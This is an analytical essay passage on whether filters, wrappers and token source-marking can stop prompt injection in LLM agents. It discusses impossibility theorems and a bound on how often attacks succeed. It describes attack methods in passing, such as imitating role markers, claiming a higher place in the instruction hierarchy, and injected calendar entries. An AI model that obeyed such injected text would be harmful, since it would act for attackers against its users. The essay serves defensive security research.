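Most products that use a filter use one that needs less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there is a language model for which no significantly faster filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are puzzles that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. Cryptographers have a candidate design from 1996 and generally believe that it works. The theorem covers only filters that let innocent prompts through, so it excludes a filter that blocks everything.

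The theorem establishes that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may be "contrived". But they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had looked like a theoretical edge case until 2016, when a thief used it to take more than $60 million. They also prove versions of the theorem for much more powerful filters, but in those the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a matching public key. Those conditions fit a deliberately corrupted model better than an ordinary agent.

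Ball and colleagues assume an untrusted model that will do the harm once the filter has let the text through. That premise is questionable for prompt injection, because an agent that recognises the text as part of an email may read it and carry on with its task. Their theorem is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from a filter that uses little compute to check incoming text. It is not evidence against training the model itself, and their conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment somewhat favours such training.

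Their result on outgoing text has a similar limit. They prove that, for some measure of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. As they acknowledge, this matters only where harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. If the harm is easy to recognise, such as sending a named file to an unapproved address, a filter is easy to build.

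Public accounts of these results often leave out their premises. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* is about filters that keep chatbots from giving out forbidden information, but a commenter under Schneier and Raghavan's January essay cited the article as proof that current models will always fail against prompt injection. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's coding agent, presents two formal results as proof that nobody can fully solve prompt injection in agents.

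One of the two, by Bhatt and colleagues, has a proof checked in Lean. It concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. No wrapper can preserve the model's usefulness, make every output strictly safe and be continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt cause only small changes in the result. For example, prompts might lie on a line along which the risk rises smoothly. To preserve usefulness, the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Continuity then forces it to leave the prompt exactly on the border unchanged too, but that prompt's risk equals the limit, and strict safety requires a risk below it. Continuity is the questionable premise here, because a filter that blocks some prompts outright is not continuous. The argument also takes the model as given, so a developer could still train a better one.

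### The price of acting on outside text

The other result in that blog post, from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, needs no cryptography and no infinite sets. Their refund email reads the same whether its claim of approval is true or false, so an agent that can't check the claim has to treat both cases alike. The argument extends to messages that differ a little. Let *u* be the probability that the agent acts on an honest request and *p* the probability that it acts on a hostile one. Let *d* measure how well an ideal judge could tell the two kinds apart from everything the agent can see, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

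*p* ≥ *u* − *d*.

This follows from the standard statistical fact that no decision rule can separate two sources better than the ideal judge. If an agent acts on 95% of honest requests and *d* is 0.1, attackers succeed at least 85% of the time. An agent that ignores all outside text has *u* = 0, so the limit does not constrain it, but it is useless. An agent that can look up approvals in the company's records has a *d* close to 1, so it can be both useful and safe.

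The inequality constrains every agent, however intelligent, but only where outside text is supposed to influence what the agent does. A user who asks for a summary of an email does not want its sender to add events to the calendar. An agent loses nothing by never adding them during a summary, so the attack with the "Pancakes" entry involves no trade-off. A refund desk does face a trade-off, because customers' messages are supposed to influence its decisions. How many attacks it should tolerate depends on how bad it is to grant a false refund compared with refusing a valid one, and a better model can't remove that choice without better information.

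### One channel, with marks in it

None of these theorems relies on the most common objection, that a model reads instructions and data as one stream. David C's article for Britain's cyber security agency does rely on it. Schneier and Raghavan put it more strongly in an October 2025 essay quoted on Simon Willison’s Weblog (2025), writing that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" and that every proposed fix gives attackers a new way in. For example, attackers can imitate the markers that separate one kind of text from another, or claim a higher rank in the instruction hierarchy.

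A shared stream can still preserve the source of each piece of text. Software can reserve certain tokens for the role tags and turn any imitation in an email into ordinary text. A short program reading from left to right could then identify the source of every token correctly. The model receives this information, but whether it uses it remains an open question. In the older models that Ye and colleagues probed, the style of a passage largely outweighed its tag.

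Some designs make the source harder to overlook by marking it inside the network. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The software can add a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

input to the network = embedding of the token + mark for its source

Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, already used such marks to show which of two passages each token belonged to. An outsider can choose the words of an email but not the mark, which the software adds afterwards. This supports the reader who told Schneier that other architectures might avoid the weakness.

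The history of ordinary computers suggests how much marking could achieve. Schneier on Security counts buffer overflows as another case of mixing data with commands, because an attacker sends so much data that the computer runs part of it as a program. Computers still keep programs and data in one memory, but since the early 2000s common processors have been able to mark parts of that memory as data and refuse to run them. This stopped many such attacks, but attackers then learned to send data that misdirects the program's legitimate code, much as Rehberger misdirected Claude Code without giving it a malicious instruction.

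A processor always enforces its marks, whereas a network has to learn what a source mark means. Training could teach the network to give marked text no authority, but that would again be a tendency that someone has to test. The tests would have to use adaptive attacks, because a trained model such as Meta-SecAlign can withstand fixed attacks and still fail against adapted ones. Marks can also be lost when a model paraphrases an email in its thinking, because the new tokens are marked as the model's own text even though their content came from the sender. FIDES's labels are not lost this way, but they make the agent complete many fewer tasks.

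Designers could guarantee that no email influences an action, whatever it contains, by removing every path through the network from marked text to the tokens of a tool call. They could prove this from the network's architecture alone. But the agent then could not copy Bob's new address from his email into a message, or move a meeting because a colleague asked.
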